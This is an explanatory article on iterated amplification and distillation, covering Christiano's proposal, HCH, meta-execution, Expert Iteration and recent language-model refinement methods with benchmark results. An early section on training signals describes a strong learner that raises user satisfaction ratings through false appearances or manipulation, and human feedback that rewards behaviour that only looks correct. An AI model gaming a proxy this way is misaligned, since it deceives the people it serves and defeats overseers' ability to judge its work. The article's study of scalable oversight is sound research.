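# Iterated amplification and distillation of deliberative reasoning

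## What is iterated amplification and distillation, and what problem does it address?

Iterated amplification and distillation is a method for training machine-learning models. A model often answers a question better if someone applies it many times, to parts of the question or to its own earlier notes, and combines the results than if it answers in one go. This takes longer, so the method trains the model to produce the better answers directly, then repeats the process with the improved model. Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI when the main paper appeared in 2018, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot perform or judge without help.

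### Where a training signal comes from

A learning system needs a training signal, which is some measure of how well it is doing, such as the correct label for an image or a reward for winning a game. Researchers usually take this signal for granted and study how best to learn from it, but OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that it has to come from somewhere. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where their training signal comes from.

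For some tasks a program can supply the signal, which Christiano and colleagues call an algorithmic signal. The rules of Go determine who won, and a few lines of code can check whether a list of numbers is in order. For other tasks no program can do this, but people can supply a human signal by labeling photographs, demonstrating how to steer a robot, or judging a system's attempts. Still other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, designing a city's transit system, or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these alone or take in enough of the relevant information to tell whether a machine has done them well. Waiting to see the results is possible in principle, but for a transit system each new data point might take ten years to arrive.

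The usual workaround is to pick something easy to measure that tends to go along with what one wants. Suppose a company cares about long-term benefit to society and trains a system to maximise users' satisfaction ratings. A weak learner may raise the ratings by being useful, because that is the easiest way it can find. A stronger one searches a wider range of behaviour and may find that false appearances or manipulation raise them more. Ratings and social benefit moved together under ordinary conditions, but hard optimisation takes the system outside those conditions. Christiano and colleagues cite this as a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Human judgement can fail in the same way. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), human feedback becomes unreliable when models overtake the people who supervise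 them, and it can reward behaviour that only looks correct.

Training a system to imitate people avoids the proxy, but makes the system only roughly as good as the people it imitates. Christiano's solution assumes that someone who cannot carry out a large task may still be able to break it into smaller tasks and do the smallest ones. OpenAI gives the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person could split this into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact, and could keep splitting until the question was whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

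### One round of the loop

Christiano's own example is smaller and uses a question-answering system, A. A is a policy, meaning a mapping from what a system observes to what it does; here it maps a question to an answer. When asked whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, A returns "I don't know." A person with access to A then tries the same question. The person asks A how to quantify solubility, and A answers that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre, and A answers 360 grams. The person asks the same about sugar, and A answers two kilograms. The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.

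A could already produce every fact in that exchange. The person chose the questions and made the final comparison, and together the person and A could do something that A could not do alone. Amplification is any procedure that applies a policy many times, with or without human help, to get better answers than one application gives. Christiano and colleagues tested a version that splits a question into parts, but asking a copy of A for a hint before answering would also count, as would having A revise a page of notes for an hour.

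Distillation, the other half of the method, means training a model to produce directly what a slower process produced. The developers would collect many questions and the answers that the person and A reached together, then train a new model to give those answers immediately. The new model answers that sugar is more soluble without using subquestions. In the next round, a person working on a harder chemistry problem can treat the comparison of salt and sugar as a single subquestion.

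Write Amp(A) for the amplified policy and number the successive models A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on. A round consists of one amplification and one distillation:

Aₙ₊₁ = a model trained so that, for each question Q, Aₙ₊₁(Q) ≈ Amp(Aₙ)(Q)

The distilled student must take less compute to run than its amplified teacher, or the compute needed would multiply with every round. Suppose each amplification makes ten calls to the policy. Amp(A) then takes ten times as much compute as A. Amplifying again without training in between gives Amp(Amp(A)), which takes a hundred calls to A, and six layers take a million. But if distillation produces an A₁ that takes no more compute to run than A₀, then Amp(A₁) takes no more than Amp(A₀) did, and the same is true of every later round. Christiano and colleagues write that, when all goes well, the final model approximates "an exponentially large team" of copies of the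 human expert, without anyone having to assemble that team.

The teacher, however, need not be much better than the student. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one copy, the model can still learn from them. A firm would not hire ten people for a 10% gain, but here the inefficiency affects only training, not the finished model. Christiano and colleagues add that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies can work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and the person in charge does not have to manage conflicting interests or office politics. The lack of conflicting interests assumes that training leaves each copy trying only to answer the question it is given, which is part of what a safety method has to establish.

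The process can start from nothing. At first A answers at random, so its subanswers are useless and Amp(A) is in effect the person working alone. The person can still answer some easy questions, and A learns to copy those answers. With easy questions out of the way, the person can answer slightly harder ones by breaking them up, and A learns these in turn. In the 2018 version there are no separate rounds at all: amplification and training run side by side, and A keeps learning from a teacher that improves as A does. A person could hardly answer every question that training requires, so a second model learns to imitate the person's part, the choosing of subquestions and combining of subanswers, and takes over most of that work. (In the experiments of that year a hand-written program stood in for the person.)

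### The precedent in board games

Two groups had already shown that a similar loop works in games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes one called Expert Iteration and tests it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The fast apprentice is a neural network that takes a position and proposes moves. The slow expert is a tree search, which plays out thousands of continuations from the position, concentrates on the moves that have gone well so far, and then picks the one it has explored most. The apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, the expert searches from each one, and the apprentice trains on the results. The newly trained apprentice then guides the next search towards promising moves.

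The Hex results show both halves of the loop. After training on the choices of a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, the network, without any lookahead, played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Putting the network inside the search produced a player that beat the plain search in 97% of games. The network made the search about twice as slow, but giving the plain search twice as many simulations would have helped much less, since that version won only 56% of games against the original.

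Anthony and colleagues also identified two factors that determine how fast the apprentice improves. The first is the gap between the apprentice and the improved expert, which limits how much the apprentice can gain in a round. The second is how close the new apprentice comes to that limit. The claim that a 10% advantage is enough therefore holds only if the apprentice loses less than that advantage in training.

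Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), developed the same algorithm independently at DeepMind and applied it to Go, in a program called AlphaGo Zero. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move along with an estimate v of who will win. A search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the network, yields better move probabilities π, and the game that follows yields a winner z, written as +1 or −1. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

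(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third discourages large parameters. The program began with random play. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the same network choosing moves without search reached only 3,055. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The Hex network caught up with the search it was imitating, but that was a plain search that stayed the same. AlphaGo Zero's search used the network itself, so each improvement in the network also strengthened the search. A loop like this can keep improving for a long time without the distilled model ever matching the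 amplified one.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano called the Go program a proof of concept for an alignment strategy, alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. But the analogy is limited because Go has an outside objective and Christiano's scheme does not. The rules of Go determine who won, regardless of the network's own evaluation, so DeepMind's team could test each new network against the old one and keep it only if it won. In Christiano's scheme, the standard for a good answer is implicit in which subquestions the person asks and how they weigh the replies. For example, someone comparing two transit designs has to decide how much extra waiting time a lower fare is worth, and the model is supposed to learn that judgement while it learns to forecast costs and ridership. OpenAI similarly distinguished iterated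 amplification, which builds a training signal from scratch, from expert iteration, which reinforces one that already exists.

Nobody has to write down a reward function for this method, so there is no crude proxy to exploit, but the method has a weaker check on whether its answers are correct. A commenter under Christiano's post observed that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even when both sides play at random, and that a question-answering system consulting copies of itself gets no comparable correction. The person's unaided answers to the easiest questions do tie the process to something outside the model, but many layers of inference may separate those answers from the questions people care about.

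### From bootstrapping to language models

Christiano had the core of the idea by December 2014, under the name "bootstrapping". A person who rates an assistant's proposed actions could consult the assistant while rating them, so a better assistant would make the person a better overseer. By October 2016 Christiano had dropped that name as too broad and was writing about "capability amplification". In a March 2017 post, Christiano alternated amplification with a training step and put the chance that the strategy could eventually yield safe, state-of-the-art agents at perhaps 50%. The comments on AlphaGo Zero came in October 2017, the day Silver and colleagues published in *Nature*. The 2018 paper used the name "iterated amplification". Another researcher's summary called the scheme "iterated distillation and amplification", the source of the common abbreviation IDA.

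Developers of language models now routinely use both amplification and distillation, mostly without human involvement. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) describes a form of amplification in which a model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a short workspace and uses it to start the next drafts. Distillation spread with DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason at length from rewards for correct final answers. Small models then acquired long reasoning by training on its output, according to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025). In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model checks its own solutions at length and trains on the ones it accepts, after which it needs only one attempt per question. In most settings, this worked better than using the same checks only when answering.

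*Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) comes closer to the full loop. The current model's attempts at problems update a store of lessons, which then shapes the next model's training. Freezing either the store or the model lowered performance on a benchmark of scientific knowledge by more than 10%, which suggests that the gains depend on the two improving together.

Much of this work descends from Expert Iteration more than from Christiano's proposal, because its training objective comes from an outside check. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers is now the standard way to make a language model reason well in a given domain.

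### Supervision and ability

The loop therefore has two uses, and success in one is little evidence of success in the other. The first is to make a model more capable at tasks such as mathematics or code, where a benchmark can measure the result. The second is to supervise a model, which requires good training signals for questions without known answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) places iterated amplification in research on this second use, known as scalable oversight, which studies how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. A benchmark cannot establish whether iterated amplification works for supervision, because the cases of interest are the ones nobody can grade.

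Using the method to improve a model's abilities is now well established. Using it to supervise models is much less so. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, though this depends on which methods count as scalable oversight. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* places Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises answers using written principles, in the same family as iterated amplification and debate. Anthropic has publicly described training its Claude models that way. The public record contains no such deployment of Christiano's original version, in which a person coordinates copies of a model to work on questions the person couldn't answer alone.

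## How can a policy be applied many times to one working state?

An amplification procedure must specify what each application of the policy reads and what it writes for the next one. The working state consists of the drafts, notes, summaries or messages passed between applications. In the salt and sugar example, it was a few questions and answers that one person could easily remember. Harder questions produce more material than any one reader can keep in mind, and researchers have proposed several ways to handle this.

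### From hints to shared memory

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019, first published in 2016) describes four designs in order of increasing power. In each, a policy A responds in one second and the amplified version has a day, enough time to consult A 86,400 times in sequence.

In the simplest design, one copy of A thinks about the situation and writes a hint. Another copy, the leader, reads the situation and the hint, then decides what to do. Christiano argues that the pair should do better than a single copy because it has twice as long to think, and it shouldn't be hard to write a hint that is better than nothing.

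A more flexible design lets the leader create copies and ask them anything. The person who compared salt and sugar was a leader in this sense. Asking one copy for one hint is a special case of this design.

Recursion lets every copy consult copies of its own when its question is too hard. Messages can also contain pointers, which are references to other agents that the recipient can question. This lets a short message represent a very large object. For example, a list of a million numbers can be a chain of agents, each of which stores one number and a pointer to the next agent. An agent can then pass on the whole list by sending a pointer to the first agent in the chain.

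The most powerful design adds a large external memory. The leader receives only the observation's location in memory, not the observation itself. Any agent can run a program on the memory and see the result, or ask another agent whether the data at some location looks random. The leader can also give a program's output as the final action. The observation and action can therefore be too large for any one copy to handle, whereas in the simpler designs the leader had to read the whole observation and write the whole action.

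### HCH

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised form of recursion with a person in every position. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), also by Christiano, defines it through a person named Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a perfect copy of himself, who can consult another, and so on, in a tree with no set depth. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

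Commenters on the post pointed out some of them. If Hugh passes a question to the machine unchanged, the copy will do the same, and no one ever works on it. Hugh can avoid this by answering whatever is easy and splitting everything else into simpler questions, as a mathematician might ask for three lemmas and then build a proof from them. But the definition doesn't require the questions to get simpler, so HCH works only if Hugh makes a habit of simplifying them.

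The definition may also have more than one solution. One commenter imagined an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it. If the machine gives that answer, Hugh gives it too, and the machine has imitated Hugh correctly. Christiano agreed that when chains of questions need not end, Hugh's behaviour alone does not determine what HCH is, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions.

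Another exchange concerned a finite tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions of the level below. The tree has 1,111,111,111 people, who together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that the tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter who had proposed the tree replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. *Capability amplification* raises the same difficulty, since the copies would have to write a good textbook on relativity even though no single copy ever understands the subject.

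Perfect copies of Hugh do not exist, so any real version has to use a model instead. Christiano writes HCHᴾ for the version in which a prediction algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P, and Christiano suspected it would be less capable.

### Meta-execution

People in HCH exchange plain questions and answers, each short enough for one person to read. Ought, a non-profit that worked on automating human deliberation, points out that this rules out questions such as why the protagonist of a certain book crashed the car. Answering requires access to the book, which is too long to include in the question. Meta-execution, which Christiano developed from the shared-memory design, avoids this limit by representing every large object as a tree of short messages.

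Each message consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. To decide what to do, the procedure writes a message asking what an agent in a certain state should do after receiving a certain input, with one pointer to the state and another to the input. It gives this message to a fresh copy of A, which sees the words but nothing behind the pointers. The copy can then do any of four things:

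- look at the message behind a pointer;
- create a new agent;
- send a message to an agent and see its reply;
- finish, by composing a reply to whoever asked the question.

Suppose a copy has to find the smallest number in a list. It sees that the first element is 7 and that a pointer leads to the rest. It asks a new copy for the smallest element in the rest, gets back 4, compares the two numbers and replies 4. The new copy handles its shorter list in the same way. No copy has to consider more than two numbers, but together they can search a list of any length.

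The final answer is also a message, and it too may be long. The procedure uses more questions to extract its contents, such as what its first character is and what remains after removing that character. If necessary, these questions can be simple enough to answer with yes or no.

A budget keeps the tree finite. The first agent might start with a billion operations. Viewing or sending a message uses one operation, and an agent that asks a question must give the recipient part of its own budget. The recipient returns whatever it does not use. An agent with no operations left must reply immediately, even if only to explain that it needs more. A copy of Hugh who kept passing on the same question would therefore eventually run out of operations, so the recursion would end, though the answer might not be good.

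Ought designed similar workspaces for people. Each person gets one question, a scratchpad for notes, and a budget to divide among subquestions, which go to other people. People spend only a short time on a workspace, perhaps 15 minutes, so no one can build up knowledge that isn't written down.

Meta-execution never overwrites a message. An agent that asks for a sorted list gets a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the unsorted one. Agents don't change either, so asking agent A a question leaves A with no memory of it. The asker gets a reply and a pointer to a new agent, A′, who remembers the exchange.

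Before an agent could safely change shared data, it would need to know who else was using the data and what they expected of it. For example, one agent might sort a list while another is halfway through counting the entries. Programmers settle such expectations separately for every program, but in meta-execution they would all have to be part of A from the start. If messages never change, an agent can ignore what others are doing and only has to judge which reply would be accurate and helpful. Ought's workspaces also never change, so if exactly the same workspace turns up twice, the system can reuse the action that someone took the first time.

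### Drafts and notes in language models

Language models usually work with a simpler arrangement. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, which appeared in October 2025, the working state consists of a draft s and a set of notes C. The model M reads the problem x along with both of these and writes a new draft:

sₜ₊₁ = M(x, sₜ, Cₜ)

An operation D then compresses the result into new notes:

Cₜ₊₁ = D(x, sₜ₊₁), where Cₜ₊₁ has at most κ tokens

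D compresses the notes to at most κ tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. D can be the same model with a different prompt, and the notes should cover agreements, contradictions, intermediate results and open questions. Because κ limits the length of the notes, the cycle of reading, writing and compressing can continue for many steps without the prompt growing. The new notes replace the old ones, and anything D leaves out is lost. Meta-execution would forbid this replacement, but here it causes no disruption because no other agent is relying on the old notes.

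A competition problem from *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is small enough to follow through the cycle. The task is to add up the divisors of 9! (9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880) that end in the digit 1. An invented run of three refinement steps might go as follows.

| After step | Draft s | Notes C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9! = 2⁷ × 3⁴ × 5 × 7. The divisors 1 and 21 end in 1. Answer: 22. | Factorisation checked. Found 1 and 21 by trial and error, so the list may be incomplete. |
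| 2 | Multiples of 2 or 5 cannot end in 1, which leaves products of 3s and 7s. Of 1, 3, 9, 27, 7, 21, 63 and 189, only 1 and 21 qualify. Answer: 22. | Ten candidates in all, with up to four 3s and at most one 7. Eight checked. Still to check: 81 and 567. |
| 3 | 81 ends in 1 and 567 does not. The divisors are 1, 21 and 81. Answer: 103. | All ten candidates checked. Answer: 103. |

The second step left the answer unchanged but greatly improved the working state by reducing the problem to two remaining checks. The most useful item in the first set of notes was the doubt about whether the list was complete. If the notes had contained only the two divisors and their sum, the model might have added 1 and 21 again, got 22 again and stopped.

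In sequential refinement, the working state is a single draft with no notes. At each step, the model receives the problem, the previous solution, and an instruction to treat that solution as unverified and improve on it. The procedure first removes the reasoning the model wrote before its solution, so any doubts in that reasoning are lost unless the solution repeats them. In one variant, the model lists the flaws in the old solution before writing a new one, and the list serves as temporary notes.

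Parallel-Distill-Refine, the parallel-draft method mentioned earlier, passes on notes instead of a draft. In pass r, the model independently writes nᵣ drafts from the problem and the previous notes, and D condenses them into one new set of notes:

sᵢ = M(x, Cᵣ₋₁) for i = 1, …, nᵣ

Cᵣ = D(x, s₁, …, sₙᵣ)

The first pass has no notes, and the last produces a single draft, which is the answer. The notes can be a summary of all the drafts or a few complete drafts, chosen either by the model's scores or at random. If each new draft starts from its own random selection, the drafts are less likely to converge on one approach too early.

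"Distill" in this name means summarising, not training. The model's parameters stay the same from the first draft to the last. The paper also calls each pass a "round", but this does not mean a round of training.

In Recursive Self-Aggregation, Venkatraman and colleagues keep a population of N complete solutions rather than shared notes. For each of the N members of the next population, their algorithm draws a new random set of K solutions from the current one and has the model combine them into a better solution. It repeats this process for T steps. The final answer is either a random member of the last population or the answer that most members agree on. If K is 1, the method amounts to sequential refinement.

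A typical setting is N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. The model reads at most four solutions at a time, but each of those four came from four others, so after two steps a solution may combine material from 16 ancestors. The chance that a given solution appears in none of a step's 16 draws is about 1%. A small population tends to fill up with variations on the same idea. In a large population, a good idea takes more steps to spread unless K is also larger.

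For the divisor problem, Venkatraman and colleagues gave a small model four candidate solutions to combine. All four mentioned that a multiple of 5 cannot end in 1, but only one noted that even numbers cannot either. The model used that observation, which leaves only ten divisors to check. It took its method of factorising 9! from another candidate, added a table that none of the candidates contained, and reached the answer 103.

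### What each step can see

Every step in the language-model designs has access to the whole problem, but in meta-execution it might be that no step does, and some abilities are lost as a result. Christiano's post *Universality and security amplification* discusses an example from the researcher Wei Dai. A person who has learned French from many examples may be able to translate a sentence without being able to explain how, and so cannot split the task into parts. If no translator looks at the entire sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough splitting, the system may have no knowledge of French and have to rely on a dictionary. Christiano was willing to accept such losses as long as the reduced system could still learn from outside sources, including human experts.

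Short notes restrict a policy less if it can look at the problem again at each step. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* compares its method to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs. A program can test whether two points in a network are connected by following links at random, while remembering little more than its current position. In a network of a million points, that position takes only 20 bits. The search takes many steps, and it works only because the program can look up the links whenever it needs them.

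Later steps can still see the problem but not the earlier drafts, so if the notes omit a correct draft, the model has to find the solution again. The paper examines four hard competition problems on which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed. On each of two of them, three of the first 32 drafts were correct. Parallel-Distill-Refine then gave the right answer in 10 of 16 runs on one and 3 of 16 on the other. A few correct drafts can therefore lead to the right answer despite many wrong ones, but they often don't. The paper tentatively attributes the lower success rate to the model failing to recognise or use the correct drafts, though the counts alone cannot rule out that the notes omitted them.

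The notes can also give too much weight to a mistaken idea, which later drafts then reinforce. The paper suggests this is why extra computation made results worse on another of the four problems. But the drop was from one correct run in 16 to none, which could easily be chance.

Recursive Self-Aggregation avoids summaries but needs long prompts. When Venkatraman and colleagues trained a model to combine solutions, they had to allow prompts of 33,792 tokens to fit four solutions of up to 8,192 tokens each. Combining more than three solutions at a time (K > 3) brought little further benefit on most tasks, possibly because the model could not make good use of so much text.

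However, discarding detail can help. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (Zhu, 2026) studies tasks in which a model has to infer a rule from a few examples. A model that repeatedly edits its own program tends to add special cases, which fit the examples but fail on new ones. Zhu's method, Hourglass reasoning, divides the work among separate calls to the model. One call works out how to describe the examples, another derives a rule and discards the rough working, and another writes a program from the description and the rule. If the program fails on an example, a further call revises the rule and rewrites the program from scratch.

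Every call in this method still includes the original examples and mainly leaves out the history of earlier attempts. Zhu also had models write out the same description and rule within one shared context, which worked substantially less well. Separating the calls therefore seems to matter more than stating the rule explicitly.

### Tracing an error

Meta-execution keeps every message, so someone who doubts an answer can follow the pointers back to the replies behind it. Each reply depends only on what one agent saw, so it can be checked on its own. But with a budget of a billion operations, nobody could check every reply by hand. An agent may also have divided a question badly, and then the answer could be wrong even if all the replies to its subquestions are correct.

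In Parallel-Distill-Refine, developers can save the old drafts, but a summary blends them, so it may be hard to tell which draft a false claim came from. Tracing the claim is easier when the notes consist of complete drafts. In Recursive Self-Aggregation, developers can record the K parents of each solution, which narrows the search, although the number of ancestors grows quickly. Developers may not have the full reasoning, however. When Venkatraman and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, Google's interface didn't give them the original reasoning, so they had the model combine summaries of it.

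### Sequential and total cost

*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* measures cost in two ways:

B_total = tokens read and written, added up over all calls to the model

B_seq = the same sum, over only the calls on the path to the final answer

The total budget stands for computation, and the sequential budget for how long the user waits. Suppose Parallel-Distill-Refine writes eight drafts, then four, then one. If each draft takes 10,000 tokens and each of the two summaries between rounds takes 5,000, the total budget is 140,000 tokens. Drafts in the same round are written in parallel, so the sequential budget counts only one draft per round plus the two summaries, which comes to 40,000. Sequential refinement could write 14 drafts with the same total budget, but it would have to write them one after another.

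In a comparison on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, both methods used 442,000 tokens in total and reached about the same accuracy. Sequential refinement generated all of its tokens on one path, over 17 steps, while Parallel-Distill-Refine had a sequential budget of 172,000 tokens. The difference in waiting time may be smaller than the difference in sequential tokens, because a summary of all the drafts cannot begin until the slowest draft is finished, even if that draft is not on the counted path.

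| Design and example setting | One step sees | Later steps receive | Calls in total | Longest chain of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCH, ten levels, ten questions each | One question and the answers to its subquestions | An answer | 1.1 billion | 10 if people ask all their questions at once |
| Meta-execution, budget of a billion operations | A few short messages | New messages, with the old ones intact | Limited by the budget | Depends on which questions have to wait |
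| Sequential refinement, 14 drafts | The problem and one solution | One solution | 14 | 14 |
| Parallel-Distill-Refine, 8, 4 and 1 drafts | The problem and the notes | Notes of at most κ tokens | 15 | 5 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation, N = 16, K = 4, T = 10 | The problem and four solutions | 16 solutions | 160 | 10 |

For trees of questions, the gap between total work and elapsed time depends on whether people ask their questions all at once or one at a time. If everyone in the ten-level HCH tree sends out all ten questions at once, the tree can finish in about ten days. If everyone waits for each answer before asking the next question, only one person works at a time, and the tree takes three million years. Most questions fall in between. The person comparing salt and sugar had to find out how to measure solubility before asking about either substance, but could then have asked about both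 at once.

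## When does repeated refinement improve an answer?

A procedure that applies a model many times uses far more computation than a single attempt, so it should at least produce a better answer, but some procedures don't. A harder test is whether refinement beats other uses of the same computation, such as writing one longer reasoning trace, or sampling many independent answers and taking the most common. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. In most of these experiments, the model's parameters stay fixed.

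### Longer traces, more drafts or a vote

*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (October 2025) tested refinement on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which sets 30 problems a year with whole-number answers. On the 2024 problems, with about 49,000 sequential tokens per problem, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9% with one long reasoning trace, 81.5% with sequential refinement, and 86.7% with Parallel-Distill-Refine, which adds parallel drafts and shared notes. On the 2025 problems, the scores were 73.5%, 77.1% and 82.9%. Each score averages 16 runs, but a ten-point gain means solving only three more problems.

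Comparing methods at equal sequential budgets favours the parallel method, because the sequential budget does not count most of its drafts. When both methods used a total of 442,000 tokens, sequential refinement scored 90.4% on AIME 2024 and Parallel-Distill-Refine scored 90.6%. Drafting in parallel cut the sequential budget to 172,000 tokens but did not improve accuracy. The paper does not name the model used in this comparison, though the scores fit Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash better than o3-mini. Across all the settings tested, sequential refinement used the total budget most efficiently with Gemini 2.5 Flash, since it discards no drafts. With o3-mini, the parallel method did better for both a given total budget and a given sequential budget.

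The way the model turns drafts into notes also matters a lot. When o3-mini wrote a summary of all its drafts, it scored between 83% and 85% on AIME 2025, depending on how long it could think. When the notes were two drafts picked at random, it scored about 72%, roughly the same as with one long trace.

Venkatraman and colleagues ran a stricter test by including a majority vote in their comparison. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, and gave the vote as many solutions as Recursive Self-Aggregation. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

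| Method | Solutions written per problem | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Programming | Multiple-choice knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Combining four solutions once | 5 | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| Sequential refinement | 10 | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Keeping solutions the model judges correct | 160 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 |
| Majority vote | 160 | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
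| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 160 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

Recursive Self-Aggregation clearly beat the vote on HMMT, beat it by only one or two problems on AIME, and did not beat it on multiple-choice questions. It also has an advantage in programming, where a simple vote cannot work because two correct programs rarely match word for word. Sequential refinement beat the vote on HMMT with a sixteenth as many solutions, though it looks weak in most columns.

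A later revision of the same paper added a test with a stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Recursive Self-Aggregation raised the model's score from 37.8% to 59.3%, which beat Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost.

The AIME scores above are weak evidence about refinement in newer models, because the exam leaves almost no room for it to improve their answers. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) selected ten of the harder AIME 2024 problems, and Gemini 3 Pro solved them in 98.75% of its attempts without refinement.

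### Anchoring on wrong drafts

Refinement assumes that a model can use what is helpful in a draft and ignore the rest. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* tested this by controlling which drafts reached the notes. In each run, the model wrote 16 drafts, then eight, then four, and two drafts from each round went forward. The experimenters used the known answers to pass on only wrong drafts in one condition and, in another, only correct drafts whenever there were any.

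Accuracy fell steeply when the notes contained only wrong drafts, and rose above the level for random selection when they contained only correct ones. The fall was larger for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper attributes the fall to anchoring, meaning that the model stays close to whatever it has just read, and o3-mini's larger fall to a weaker ability to check solutions, since a model that always recognised a wrong draft could have put it aside and started again. But some of the fall may come from losing the correct drafts that random selection would sometimes have included, rather than from anchoring.

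In February 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported a comparison that avoided this problem. They measured how well a model did after reading a wrong draft and how well it did without one. They tested 11 models on eight tasks, using problems that strong open models solved on some attempts but not others. The prompt told the model to verify the draft before writing its own solution. Most open models lost around 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics problems. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was the worst affected, falling from 51.9% to 17.5% on the selected AIME 2024 problems after reading one wrong draft. GPT-5 fell only from 88.8% to 88.1% on those problems, but from 87.5% to 81.7% on the AIME 2025 selection. Because of cost, the researchers tested proprietary models only on mathematics.

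Telling the model that the draft was wrong and warning it not to copy the answer did not solve the problem. To find out why, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Every solution has a tree structure, so one can count the edits needed to turn one solution into another. Solutions written after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong.

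The results were more mixed when a model worked out for itself that the draft was wrong. Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. Good verification is therefore not always enough, because a model can reject a draft and still follow its reasoning.

Refinement can make a model this susceptible less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy declined as it repeatedly revised its own solutions, while a majority vote among independent solutions from the same model improved steadily as the number of solutions grew.

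One partial remedy is to filter the drafts first. The model writes a general strategy without seeing the drafts, then uses that strategy to decide which of their steps to keep. On a selection of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% with no draft, 16.9% with a wrong draft and 43.7% with a filtered one. The larger Nemotron model scored 66.8%, 49.4% and 68.5% under the same conditions. Filtering at least doubles the computation needed to answer, and it did not always restore the accuracy the model had without a draft.

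### Training a model to use drafts

Training might make a model less susceptible to wrong drafts. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples in which it checks a draft, finds an error and then solves the problem from scratch. Its score after reading a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the AIME 2024 selection, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 selection. It also became worse at using correct drafts, apparently because it had become too ready to start again.

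*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* instead trained a model on the refinement procedure itself. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a model for solving a problem in one long trace, so the model gets no practice with notes. Here, half of each batch was ordinary problems. For the other half, the model wrote four drafts, condensed them into notes, and wrote a final solution from the notes. It earned a reward if an automatic check found its final answer correct.

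The model had eight billion parameters, and the table gives its AIME scores as of October 2025.

| Training | 2024, one trace | 2024, with notes | 2025, one trace | 2025, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 47.50 | 62.92 | 35.00 | 47.50 |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.50 | 75.83 | 59.58 | 65.83 |
| Then mixed reinforcement learning instead | 69.58 | 79.17 | 57.50 | 67.50 |
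| Ordinary, then mixed | 70.00 | 80.83 | 61.25 | 70.42 |

Continuing to train the ordinary model on the mixture gave the best result, raising its AIME 2024 score from 75.83% to 80.83%. Some of that gain may come from the additional training itself, since the comparison has no model that received more ordinary training. A fairer test replaced ordinary training with the mixture for the same number of steps, and the gain was 3.3 points, or one problem in 30. The mixture also used considerably more hardware, because each final solution needed four drafts first.

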